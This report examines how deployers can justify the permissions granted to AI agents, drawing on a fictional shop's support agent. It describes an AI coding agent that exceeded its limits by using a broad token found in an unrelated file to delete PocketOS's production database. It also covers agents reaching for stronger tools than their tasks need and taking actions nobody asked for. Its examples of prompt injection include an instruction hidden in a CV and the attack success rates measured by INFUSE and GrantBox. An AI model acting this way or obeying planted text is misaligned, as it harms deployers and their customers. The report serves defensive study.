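# Justifying the Capabilities and Permissions Granted to an AI Agent

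## What does it mean to justify an agent's permissions?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work, has to decide which data it may read, which systems it may change and whom it may write to. Justifying those permissions means explaining, in a way someone else can check, why the agent needs them and what keeps it from going further. System administrators have always had to decide what each program and employee may access, but agents make this harder, mainly because nobody writes down an agent's steps in advance.

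### A shop's support agent

The running example is a made-up online shop. Customers write in about late parcels, wrong sizes and double charges, and the shop wants an agent to answer them. Its managers are considering six permissions for the agent.

| Candidate permission | What it would let the agent do | A ticket that seems to call for it |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Open customers' messages and earlier replies | Any ticket |
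| Read orders | See what a customer bought and when it shipped | A late parcel |
| Read customer records | See names, addresses, phone numbers and past purchases | A parcel sent to an old address |
| Issue refunds | Send money back for an order | A double charge |
| Send email | Write to addresses outside the shop | Any ticket that needs a reply |
| Edit customer accounts | Change a stored address or login email | A customer who has moved |

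Each of the six permissions looks reasonable by itself. The shop could grant them all in an afternoon and the agent would probably work, which is roughly why a deployer needs some discipline in granting permissions.

The shop is the deployer here, and choices other companies have already made limit its options. The model developer trained the model, which determined how well it understands a complaint and how easily a stranger's text can mislead it. The tool providers wrote the ticketing, order, payment and email software and decided how finely the shop can divide up access. If the payment service offers a single permission that covers both refunds and payouts to new bank accounts, the shop cannot grant refunds alone without building something between the agent and the service. But the shop has to justify the agent's permissions, because it knows what job the agent has there and the developer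 and providers do not.

Another reason to work at this level is that researchers still have a limited understanding of how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to the risk of people losing control of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make this point and therefore concentrate on where the model works, what resources it can reach and what it may do with them. They advise asking first whether the task needs a given resource at all, and only then cutting the permissions on it to the minimum.

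### Tools, credentials and inherited access

A language model without tools only produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how such a model lists the steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. Tools carry out those steps for the user. A tool is a piece of software with a name, a description and some inputs. The model writes a request, such as a lookup of order 4471, and the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before it picks its next step. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or gives up.

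Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port. A tool provider publishes an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data in the standard form, and any compatible AI application can connect to it. The shop might connect one server for tickets, another for orders and a third for payments.

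To use the order system, the tool also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that shows the request comes from someone entitled to make it. The crudest arrangement is to give the tool the owner's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most web services now follow, describes the problems with sharing passwords. The outside application gets far more access than it needs, the owner cannot limit how long that access lasts, and the only way to cut off one application is to change the password for all of them. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the site trusts, and that server issues a token to the printing service, which never receives her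 password. An OAuth scope is a named permission attached to such a token, such as "orders:read", and the service that owns the data decides which scopes exist.

In principle, the shop can simply give its agent a few narrow tokens, but access controls are looser in practice. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification makes authorization optional. For a server that runs on the same machine as the agent and communicates with it directly, the specification tells implementers to skip the OAuth procedure and take credentials from the environment, meaning whatever keys the machine makes available to the program. The project's security guidance tells applications to warn users that such local servers run with the same privileges as the application that launched them.

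Even with OAuth, an agent can request too many permissions by default. A server should name the scopes that a request needs. If it does not, the agent's software asks for every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol project means that list to hold only a bare minimum, but its guidance describes publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. According to the guidance, the software requests the whole list because general-purpose software typically lacks the domain knowledge to choose scopes. The choice therefore passes to the authorization server and the person looking at the consent screen. If that person clicks "allow" without thinking about the support agent's job, nobody has considered whether the job requires those scopes.

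An agent can also have access that no one chose to give it. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, uses the security term "ambient authority" for the access a program has because of where it runs: the keys stored in its environment, the internal network it can reach, and the commands it can execute. An agent started from an employee's laptop can often do whatever that employee can do, and one running under a service account (a login that belongs to a program, not a person) can do whatever the account can do. Goel describes a company assistant that works under organisation-wide credentials, so an employee with no access to a code repository can ask the assistant for its contents. This requires no software flaw. In a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Goel found that the agent obtained secrets from its environment in all ten runs without a safeguard.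 Ten runs of one set-up cannot establish how often this happens in real companies, but they suggest that it takes little effort.

### Capability, permission and authority

People use these three words loosely, and arguments about agents go wrong when they slide into each other.

A capability is something the agent can do, given its model, tools and surroundings. For example, the support agent can write a convincing apology in Portuguese because its model can, even though nobody granted it that capability.

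A permission allows an agent to perform a kind of operation on a kind of resource, whether or not the agent ever does so. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds has that permission even in a month when no customer asks for a refund. A grant is a set of permissions given to an agent together.

Authority is everything the agent could do with the permissions and credentials it holds. Suppose the shop's "read orders" tool accepts any database command and runs under an account that can also delete orders. Deletion is then within the agent's authority, although the table of six doesn't list it. A lot of well-meant justifications fail because the managers argued about the listed permissions rather than the authority behind them.

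*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, makes similar distinctions. It separates the tools an agent can call from the operations it is allowed to perform, and uses "approval" only for a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or a wider grant.

In computer security, "capability" has a second meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. "Capability token" is the less confusing name for that ticket. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026), "capabilities" are the features that an application and a server each declare that they support. A sentence such as "we restricted the agent's capabilities" could therefore mean that someone retrained the model, removed a token or turned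 off a protocol feature.

### The principle of least privilege

Nearly every discussion of agent permissions starts from the principle of least privilege, which is also in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Military need-to-know is an older version of the same idea.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives practical reasons for the principle of least privilege. A program with few privileges does less damage when it makes a mistake. When fewer programs have privileges, there are fewer ways for them to interact badly, and investigators have fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. In the paper's example, an airline lets its human reservation agents make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply, but it might not let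 them print the full list of bookings. That way, a police request for a passenger list has to go to the right level of management. The reservation agents may be honest, but they don't need the list to do their job.

Fail-safe defaults, another principle in the same paper, explains why the deployer has to justify an agent's permissions. The agent should start with no access, and the designer should argue for each addition, not for each exclusion. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that people notice a missing permission sooner than an unnecessary one. If the shop forgets to let its agent read orders, it will find out when the first customer asks about a late parcel. An unneeded permission to edit customer accounts doesn't stop anything from working, so it can go unnoticed for years.

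They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings", not as absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble, and the designer should either account for that trouble or show that it does not matter. So a shop that grants more than the minimum has not automatically done wrong. It might have a good reason, such as a payment service that offers no narrower scope, but it has to give that reason.

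### Why agents strain the principle

Least privilege refers to "the job", which is fairly definite for conventional software. Programmers specify in the code which component calls which, so an administrator can in principle read a payroll program and list the files it opens. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent assembles its sequence of steps while it runs. The plan may therefore not exist yet when the shop grants access.

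The same task can also be done in different ways that need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that has to write a report. It could process approved records locally, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan might be necessary for that plan but not for the task. The support agent has a similar choice on a smaller scale. It could confirm a customer's identity by asking for an order number or by opening the full customer record. We can't determine which permissions are necessary until someone decides how the agent should do the job.

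Prompt injection also makes an agent's permissions harder to justify. It is text in an email, web page or file that the agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between its operator's instructions and a stranger's data. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix the problem, and concludes that an injection can do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

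Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, planted malicious instructions in the files, settings and program output that agents met while doing 40 realistic computing tasks. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% by model. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports much higher rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 generation in control of physical devices, between 82% and 91% across five combinations of model and reasoning effort, with no refusals. The exact figures match nine and ten out of eleven, so they may be based on few cases. The two studies used different tasks and models, so together they do not establish a trend, but they do show that a recent model cannot be assumed to recognise these attacks.

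This is a practical concern for the support agent because strangers write every ticket it opens. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under a strict reading, a support agent that has opened a customer's ticket could do only what that customer can do. Its "read orders" permission would cover only that customer's orders, and it could request a refund but not issue one. Many shops would find that too strict, but the rule is still useful for measuring how much a shop trusts whoever writes in when it grants the agent all six permissions.

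Agents also combine tools. Goel notes that a chain of calls can do harm even when no single call is unsafe. For example, an agent might retrieve confidential information, summarise it and send the summary outside the company. Saltzer and Schroeder hoped that least privilege would limit the interactions among privileged programs. In an agent with six tools, all of those interactions happen inside one program, and text from outside can influence which of them occur.

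### Four claims

A deployer who wants to justify a grant therefore has to defend more than a list. The justification makes four claims:

1. The grant is sufficient: with these permissions, the agent can complete its tasks.
2. Each part is necessary: without any one of these permissions, the agent could no longer complete them.
3. The parts are acceptable together: no combination of the permissions opens up a harm that the deployer is unwilling to risk.
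4. The stated limits are enforced: software outside the model blocks whatever the grant does not allow.

Any of these can hold while another fails. An administrator's password would give the shop's agent sufficient access, but far more than necessary. "Read customer records" and "send email" could both be necessary and still be unsafe together, because a ticket with a hidden instruction might get the agent to email the records to an outsider. Enforcement can also fail when the policy is good. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who approves sending one summary to one person, Alice, but the system turns this approval into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service correctly finds the credential valid, and would also accept it for sending the summary to Bob.

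The claims also differ in how well they can be supported, and a written record of the decision should reflect this. The shop can test sufficiency by watching the agent answer tickets. Necessity takes more work to test, since someone has to remove permissions and see what breaks. Acceptability in combination is the hardest to support. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, and a system's designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat to prove that it meets such a requirement.

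## How over-permissioned are deployed agents?

Over-granting means giving an agent permissions that its tasks do not need. To measure it, researchers have to know which permissions the agent holds and which ones its tasks require. Companies rarely publish what permissions their agents hold, and often nobody has written down what the tasks require. Researchers have therefore measured things that are easier to observe, such as how many permissions go unused, what the code of agents' tools can do, and which apps request more permissions than similar apps. People can easily mistake these figures for a rate of over-granting.

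### Unused permissions before agents

Companies gave software too much access long before they had agents. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that people and programs used 1% of the cloud permissions they had been granted, based on more than 500 risk assessments across Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. "Workload identities", meaning apps, scripts, virtual machines and other software with its own login, used less than 5% of theirs, and more than 80% of them had used none in the previous 90 days. An agent that runs under a service account is also a workload identity, so these figures are the closest baseline for the shop's support agent.

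These percentages are low partly because administrators hold so many permissions. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 permissions across the clouds and classed over half of all identities as "super admins" with access to everything. Someone with 40,000 permissions has to use 400 different ones to reach 1%, and hardly any job involves that. So the figure mostly reflects how freely companies hand out administrator roles, and it is much less informative about a service account that someone set up with care. An unused permission may also be necessary. For example, a company needs someone who can restore a backup, even if nobody has to do it for years.

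Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gives 2% instead, out of "51,000 permissions granted" to 209 million identities. If most of those identities hold any permissions, 51,000 is too few to be a count of individual grants, so Microsoft was probably counting kinds of permission. In that case the two reports measure different things, and the change from 1% to 2% doesn't mean companies became more careful.

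Microsoft's 2023 report also ends with an invitation to try its software for finding unused permissions, and Microsoft does not explain how it chose the organisations it assessed. Permiso, another cloud security company, found in 2022 that users and roles used 5.3% of the permissions they were granted, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. Even vendors of tools that check cloud systems for risky settings used only 11% of the permissions their customers gave them, Permiso found. Both companies profit from alarm about permissions, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. Still, most cloud permissions plausibly go unused, and an agent that inherits an existing account will also inherit its unused permissions.

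### What the code of MCP tools can do

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first large measurement of agents' tools, analyzed the source code of 2,562 applications from MCP Market, a directory of MCP servers. Software parsed each application's own code, excluding third-party libraries, to find calls to functions on a list of sensitive operations. It found network calls in 1,438 applications (56%) and system calls, such as starting another program, in 1,237 (48%). File operations appeared in 613 (24%) and low-level memory operations in 25 (1%).

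A tool that fetches weather forecasts has to use the network, so a network call is not evidence of over-granting. The scan shows what programmers built into the tools, but not whether it was more than the tools needed, because Li and colleagues did not compare each tool with its job.

The scan can also understate the problem. A local MCP server inherits the privileges of the application that starts it, so a server with no file operations in its code may still be able to read all the user's files, and so may an attacker who takes it over. One of Li and colleagues' case studies is a server that might appear on a list of permissions as "publish blog posts". It runs commands on the local machine without properly checking the text it puts into them. By their analysis, an attacker could insert other commands and reach entire code repositories, including stored credentials.

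Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular applications are riskier. They report 1,837 sensitive calls for applications with at most ten stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site where users star projects they like, and far fewer for popular ones. However, the totals in that table add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications in the study. The 1,837 must therefore be applications, not calls. Once we divide by the number of applications in each group, the pattern reverses:

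| GitHub stars | Applications | Applications with system calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 834 | 45% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 238 | 47% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 112 | 68% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| More than 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Popular projects probably just have more code, and a larger program is more likely to include code that starts another program. Still, a deployer who picks a well-known MCP server because it seems safer should not assume it does less.

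### How MCP servers obtain their access

*An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) examined fewer servers in more depth. The researchers collected 1,609 open-source servers with more than 20 GitHub stars and drew 200 at random. They traced the functions each tool in the sample could call, starting from the point where an agent invokes the tool. A language model then picked out the calls that involve privileges, such as reading a private database, and the researchers checked its choices by hand.

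The 200 servers contained 2,923 tools and averaged 40.74 privileged calls per server, or 2.79 per tool. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tool should ideally have one function and make one privileged call, and that many tools may therefore violate least privilege. The one-call standard seems too strict. The shop's refund tool should make two privileged calls, one to look up the order and then one to send the money, and removing the lookup would make it more dangerous.

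The average also depends heavily on one very large server. Amazon's server for managing its cloud services makes more than 2,000 of the roughly 8,150 calls, and without it the average drops below 31. Yet Amazon gave this server unusually specific limits. Zhang and colleagues report that in some sensitive settings it can change only data it wrote itself. A server with many privileged calls can therefore be more tightly controlled than a smaller one.

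About 40% of the calls fetch public content from the internet, and 24% read private data from remote services. Another 29% run commands or change files on the local machine, change remote data, or manage cloud resources, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most dangerous categories. These tools therefore do much more than look things up, but that alone doesn't make their permissions unnecessary.

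Zhang and colleagues then looked at how the servers get authorization for these calls. Of the 200 servers, 95 use a simple access token that the user creates by hand and pastes into a settings file. Nine use a password, only six use OAuth, and five use another method. The remaining 85 have no authorization step of their own. They rely on the user to approve each tool call and then act with the user's rights on the machine.

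The headline figure of 52% combines tokens and passwords, which Zhang and colleagues say violate least privilege. This is nearly always true of passwords, but tokens vary. Many services offer a single token for everything, and Zhang and colleagues argue that users tend to choose the broadest, longest-lasting option because narrow tokens are tedious to set up. That is plausible, but they studied the servers' code, not the tokens people supply. They count a token for one read-only database the same as a token for an entire company account.

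The sample leaves out less popular projects and everything written in languages other than Python and TypeScript. Zhang and colleagues note that cloud providers often write their official servers in Go, so the study may miss some of the most powerful ones.

### Comparing apps with their peers

To identify excess permissions, researchers need some idea of which permissions an app ought to have. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) inferred this from other apps with the same purpose. The study looked at third-party apps for Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Outlook, Word and Teams. Most of these are conventional apps, not agents, but they get access to a company's email, files and calendars through OAuth scopes, as the shop's agent might.

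Longo and colleagues found more than 8,000 apps but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. For many of the others, the permissions become visible only after someone installs the app, and most of the automated installations failed. The 1,069 apps are therefore not a random sample. Administrators face the same obstacle, since they cannot properly justify granting permissions they have not seen.

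The researchers used software to sort the apps by description into 24 groups, such as file management or workspace booking. Within each group, they ran three algorithms that look for unusual combinations of permissions. All three flagged the same 139 apps, or 13% of the sample.

Some of the flagged requests are hard to explain. The project-management app monday.com requests permission to change how every user in the organisation logs in. Officely, an app for booking desks, requests permission to delete any chat message in the company. Vacation Tracker can edit every employee's calendar because it requests an "application permission", which works across the whole organisation without anyone signed in. A "delegated permission" would limit the app to what the signed-in user can access.

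But an unusual app is not necessarily over-permissioned. Longo and colleagues examined eight flagged apps by hand and write that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions support this for only four. Of the other four, TeamOrgChart requested too little access to do its job. Brochesia and Vizerto stood out because they used permissions restricted to a particular team or chat, which is good practice but rare. Podio had broad permissions that fit its purpose of automating workflows.

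Peer comparison also misses excessive permissions that are common to a whole group. HubSpot and Applauz describe themselves as notification tools, yet they request permission to read Teams conversations. The algorithms rated both as normal because many notification apps do the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers used as a second reviewer, flagged the mismatch. The true share of over-permissioned apps could therefore be above or below 13%. Longo and colleagues also never ran the apps, so they could not see which permissions the apps used.

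The type of excess may be the more useful result. GPT-5.2 labelled most of the highly unusual apps as having permissions that matched their purpose but posed a risk, typically because the permissions were too broad. Mindomo, a mind-mapping app, has to save its maps, but the permission it requests covers all files in the organisation. The shop could make the same mistake by granting "read orders", because its agent may only need the orders of the customer who wrote in. A justification has to cover how far a permission reaches as well as what kind of operation it allows.

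### Why surveys of firms add little

In surveys, firms can report how their agents behaved in real use, which code scans cannot show. In one industry survey, 65% of firms said that agents had acted beyond their intended scope, but this figure does not directly measure over-granting.

A firm that saw one odd action from one of its 500 agents counts the same as a firm that sees them daily. The person answering also needs to know the intended scope, and if nobody wrote it down, the answer depends on that person's memory and on how recently something went wrong. Acting out of scope is different from holding too many permissions. The support agent needs permission to email customers, and it could use that permission to email the wrong one. It could also hold an administrator's password for a year without using it, and the shop would truthfully answer that its agent had stayed within scope.

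Security companies pay for many surveys of this kind and sell products for the problem the surveys describe. Microsoft has the same conflict of interest with its cloud figures, but it drew them from permission records rather than opinions. Firms could produce much better evidence by comparing their agents' permissions with a few months of activity logs.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. The incident has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI.

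Accounts differ on how the agent got its access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* attributes the deletion to a decision to let the agent operate with production-level access, which would be a clear case of over-granting. The companies involved give a different account. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task.

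Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes, including the one with the production data. The agent sent a single request that deleted the database within nine seconds.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine. The token was "account scoped", Railway's broadest type, with access to everything in a customer's account. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives the same explanation. Crane blames Railway for much of the damage and was already talking to lawyers, so the two sides had little reason to coordinate their stories. Their agreement about the token makes their version more credible than TechSpot's.

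Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted and that each one is "effectively root", meaning it has full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower types existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, suggests that each is partly right. Customers can limit a token to one workspace or to a single environment within a project, but none of the token types they create in the dashboard is limited to particular operations, such as managing domains. In the Railway forum thread *API token read only access*, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token, and someone replied that tokens should inherit the access of the user who creates them.

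A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the loss, but one limited to the production environment might not have. Even if Crane had wanted it only for domains, it would apparently still have covered the production volumes.

The loss was therefore possible because the agent could delete production volumes. A justification for that permission fails first on necessity, since neither the agent's staging task nor Crane's work on domains required it. Yet PocketOS could have written a careful justification for the agent and still missed the problem, because nobody had granted the token to the agent and so it would not have been listed. The agent could use the token because it was on a machine where the agent could read files and run commands, which is the ambient authority that Goel describes.

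The claim of enforcement fails too. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Crane says that Cursor's instructions also warned against destructive actions, but all of these were text for the model to read. Railway's system confirmed that the token was valid and carried out the request.

The permissions in this case also fail on acceptability in combination, though this is a weaker point. A coding agent often needs to read files and send requests over the internet, but with both permissions it can use any credential it finds. Sufficiency is harder to judge. The credential mismatch may mean that the agent lacked something it needed for its task, but Crane doesn't give enough detail to tell.

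Crane also published the agent's written "confession", in which it lists the rules it broke and says it guessed. This is weak evidence about the cause because the model wrote it afterwards, in response to a question, and a language model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The token and the request to Railway are better evidence.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. It now keeps volumes deleted through such requests recoverable for 48 hours, as it already did for volumes that people deleted through the website. This change reduces the harm the same token would do, but the token would still be unnecessary.

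We can't estimate from one incident how many agents are in this position, but the incident shows why the shop needs to look beyond its table of six permissions. If an employee has left an administrator's token for the payment service on the computer where the support agent runs, and the agent can read files there, the agent can do whatever that token allows.

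## Do agents use authority they do not need?

An administrator's token would do the shop no harm if the support agent could reach it but never used it. Over-granting would be a much smaller problem if agents reliably chose the weakest permission that would do the job. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether they do. They usually offered a model a weaker and a stronger tool that would both work, and recorded which one it called. In one such test, the rate of over-use, meaning calls to the stronger tool, ranged from under 3% for one model to 65% for another.

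### Choosing between tools that all work

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent a user's request and six tools, three weaker and three stronger, any one of which can complete the request. In one scenario, a user wants to enrol a student in a biology course, and the agent can use either the ordinary advising system or an administrator's tool that skips the checks. Two language models and two human reviewers checked that the weaker tools were sufficient, because using a stronger tool would be reasonable if they were not.

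Yang and colleagues also made the weaker tools unreliable. The first call to each one returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a service being briefly unavailable, and a second call succeeds. The stronger tools always work. A scenario counts as over-use if the agent calls a stronger tool within the first five turns and before trying all three weaker ones. The over-use rate is the number of such scenarios divided by 544.

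Six of the eleven models over-used their tools in more than 30% of the scenarios. Two small models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Model size doesn't fully explain these differences, since Qwen3.5-397B is about fifty times as large as Qwen3-8B and still over-used its tools in a third of the scenarios.

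The temporary errors had a large effect. Of 544 scenarios, GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in 5, moved to one after trying one weaker tool in 13, and did so after trying two weaker tools in 35. These numbers are small, but other models show the same pattern more strongly. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the benchmark in October and added a version in which nothing fails. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool than it needed in 8.1% of scenarios without failures and 56.6% with them.

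The shop's refund tool will occasionally time out too. If the agent also has a tool for editing customer accounts, and that tool happens to accept changes to store credit, the agent might credit the customer's account instead. The customer would be happy, but the agent would have bypassed any limit the shop had set on refunds.

### What the over-use rate leaves out

The over-use rate excludes cases where an agent tries each weaker tool once and then turns to a stronger one. Parkinson and colleagues also counted those cases, and for some models the resulting figure was much higher. In their rerun, Kimi K2.5 had an over-use rate of 18.0% but called a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

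Whether these later calls are over-use is debatable. By then all three weaker tools had failed once, so the agent had some reason to try something else. But the error messages described temporary faults, and a second call to any of the weaker tools would have worked. The simulation is a little unfair, because one error message includes a request to wait 120 seconds and the agent has no way to wait.

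An agent can also have a low over-use rate because it gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in both studies, but in the rerun it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It typically tried each weaker tool once, got three errors and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. The shop would probably want that for a refund, but an agent that quits after a brief outage isn't much use when a customer asks about a late parcel.

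The two studies also found different rates for LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the rate depends on more than which model is tested. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9%, and Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9%. In the rerun, the model often responded to its first error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which ended the scenario before it could escalate. Parkinson and colleagues note that the order of the tools and the way they served the models differed from the original. The default prompts printed in the two papers also differ slightly.

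### The pull of convenient tools

ToolPrivBench describes its tools in neutral language and makes them roughly equally easy to call. Real tools are not so even, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, tested what happens when the broader tool is also the handier one. They organised their tests around skills, which are written instructions for a type of task that also say what the agent may do. In the first test, a model picks one of 20 skills for a request. In the second, it receives a skill and picks the tools to carry it out. Every skill and tool has a place on a ladder of five levels, which the model cannot see:

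| Level | What it allows | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0, observe | See summary information | Check whether an order has shipped |
| 1, read | Open particular records | Read one customer's messages |
| 2, modify | Make changes that can be undone | Correct a stored address |
| 3, execute | Take one action that cannot be undone | Issue a refund |
| 4, bulk or administer | Act on many records at once | Refund every order from last week |

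The ladder ranks every permission on a single scale, but reading a customer's messages is not obviously milder than correcting an address.

Across ten models, between 31% and 53% of skill choices were at a higher level than the request needed. In the tool test, between 44% and 61% of answers included a tool outside the minimal set. Li and colleagues emphasise a higher "fail rate", which also counts empty and unreadable answers, and the models rank differently on it. GPT-5.4 had the worst fail rate in the tool test, 66.6%, but the lowest share of over-privileged answers, 43.8%.

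In *FORTIS*, models failed the tool test much more often when a broader tool was more convenient. The lower-level tools need more arguments, which are details the caller has to supply. To count messages with the narrow email tool, a model must name a folder and an account, while a broader tool called "inbox_summary" needs no arguments. On requests designed around this difference, fail rates were between 75.0% and 97.8%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 4.5% on straightforward requests to 97.8% on these.

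A likely reason is that a model that doesn't know a folder's name must guess it or take another step to find it, while the broad tool doesn't need the name. The test probably exaggerates the effect, because the model had to list all its calls at once and couldn't look anything up first. Some of the descriptions also favoured the broad option. In one, the skill could organise emails in bulk "with fewer parameters". Still, the shop can easily apply this result by having its software fill in the customer's number from the ticket, which makes the narrow order lookup the easiest tool to call.

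The overall rates are more doubtful than the effect of convenience. In the tool test, any tool outside the minimal set counts as over-privilege, even a harmless extra lookup. In the online-shopping part, none of the ten models matched the reference answer more than 2.2% of the time, and three never did, so the reference answers may be too strict. Two of the researchers checked 200 questions and agreed on 96.5% of them, which is some reassurance, but only about a third of those questions came from online shopping.

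Li and colleagues also report that between 17% and 29% of answers in the tool test had too few tools. They didn't count these answers as failures, so their claim that models always fail in the direction of more privilege follows from how they defined failure.

### Extra actions on ordinary tasks

In both benchmarks, the researchers gave the model a tempting tool. Coding agents can take unauthorised actions without one, because a command line already lets them do almost anything the account allows. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a test of whether agents do things the user never authorised while completing a harmless task. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the results of roughly 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of cases when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, and in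 17.1% when it did not.

*SNARE* (2026) found such actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs across 20 pairings of agents and models. The researchers built and filtered the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday work.

It is therefore worth adding a sentence to the prompt that tells an agent its limits, but this isn't a safeguard, since PocketOS's agent had safety rules and they didn't stop it.

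Agents seem much less inclined to make up access that nobody documented. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with six tools and found that the models used undocumented parameters in only 0.78% of cases. The researchers classed the models' written reasoning as expressing unsafe intent in 65.95% of cases, and a stricter system prompt didn't reduce that figure. But it was above 80% for tools that run code or query databases, so it may partly reflect how risky the tools are.

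### Real tools under attack

In the experiments so far, nobody was trying to mislead the agents. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that someone was trying to mislead in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. Their test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for cloud systems, databases, email and files. They generated 100 ordinary requests, which need 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones, such as requests to destroy data or send it to an outsider. They gave each malicious request a plausible reason and planted it in material the agent would encounter during an ordinary task.

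The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when agents decided on each step as they went, and 79.05% when agents wrote a full plan first. Planning helped three of the four models, but DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse with a plan.

These rates are far above the 19.6% average in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The models and attacks differed, and Zhang and colleagues tested no defences, so the 90% rate doesn't predict how a protected system would perform. GrantBox also doesn't measure over-use itself, because the agents were following someone's instructions.

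An agent's restraint in calm conditions is weak evidence of how it will behave under attack. ToolPrivBench and GrantBox both tested Gemini 3 Flash. It over-used its tools in about 17% of ToolPrivBench scenarios, but in GrantBox, 94.6% of the attacks on it succeeded when it decided step by step. The support agent reads messages from strangers all day, so the shop can't treat a good ToolPrivBench score as evidence that the agent will leave its stronger permissions alone.

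### Instructions and labels

Models may overuse tools because they can't tell which ones are powerful. Parkinson and colleagues tested this by adding a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". They compared the labels with a plain instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same level before moving to more powerful ones. They ran eight models through all 544 scenarios with no help, with only the labels, with only the instruction, and with both.

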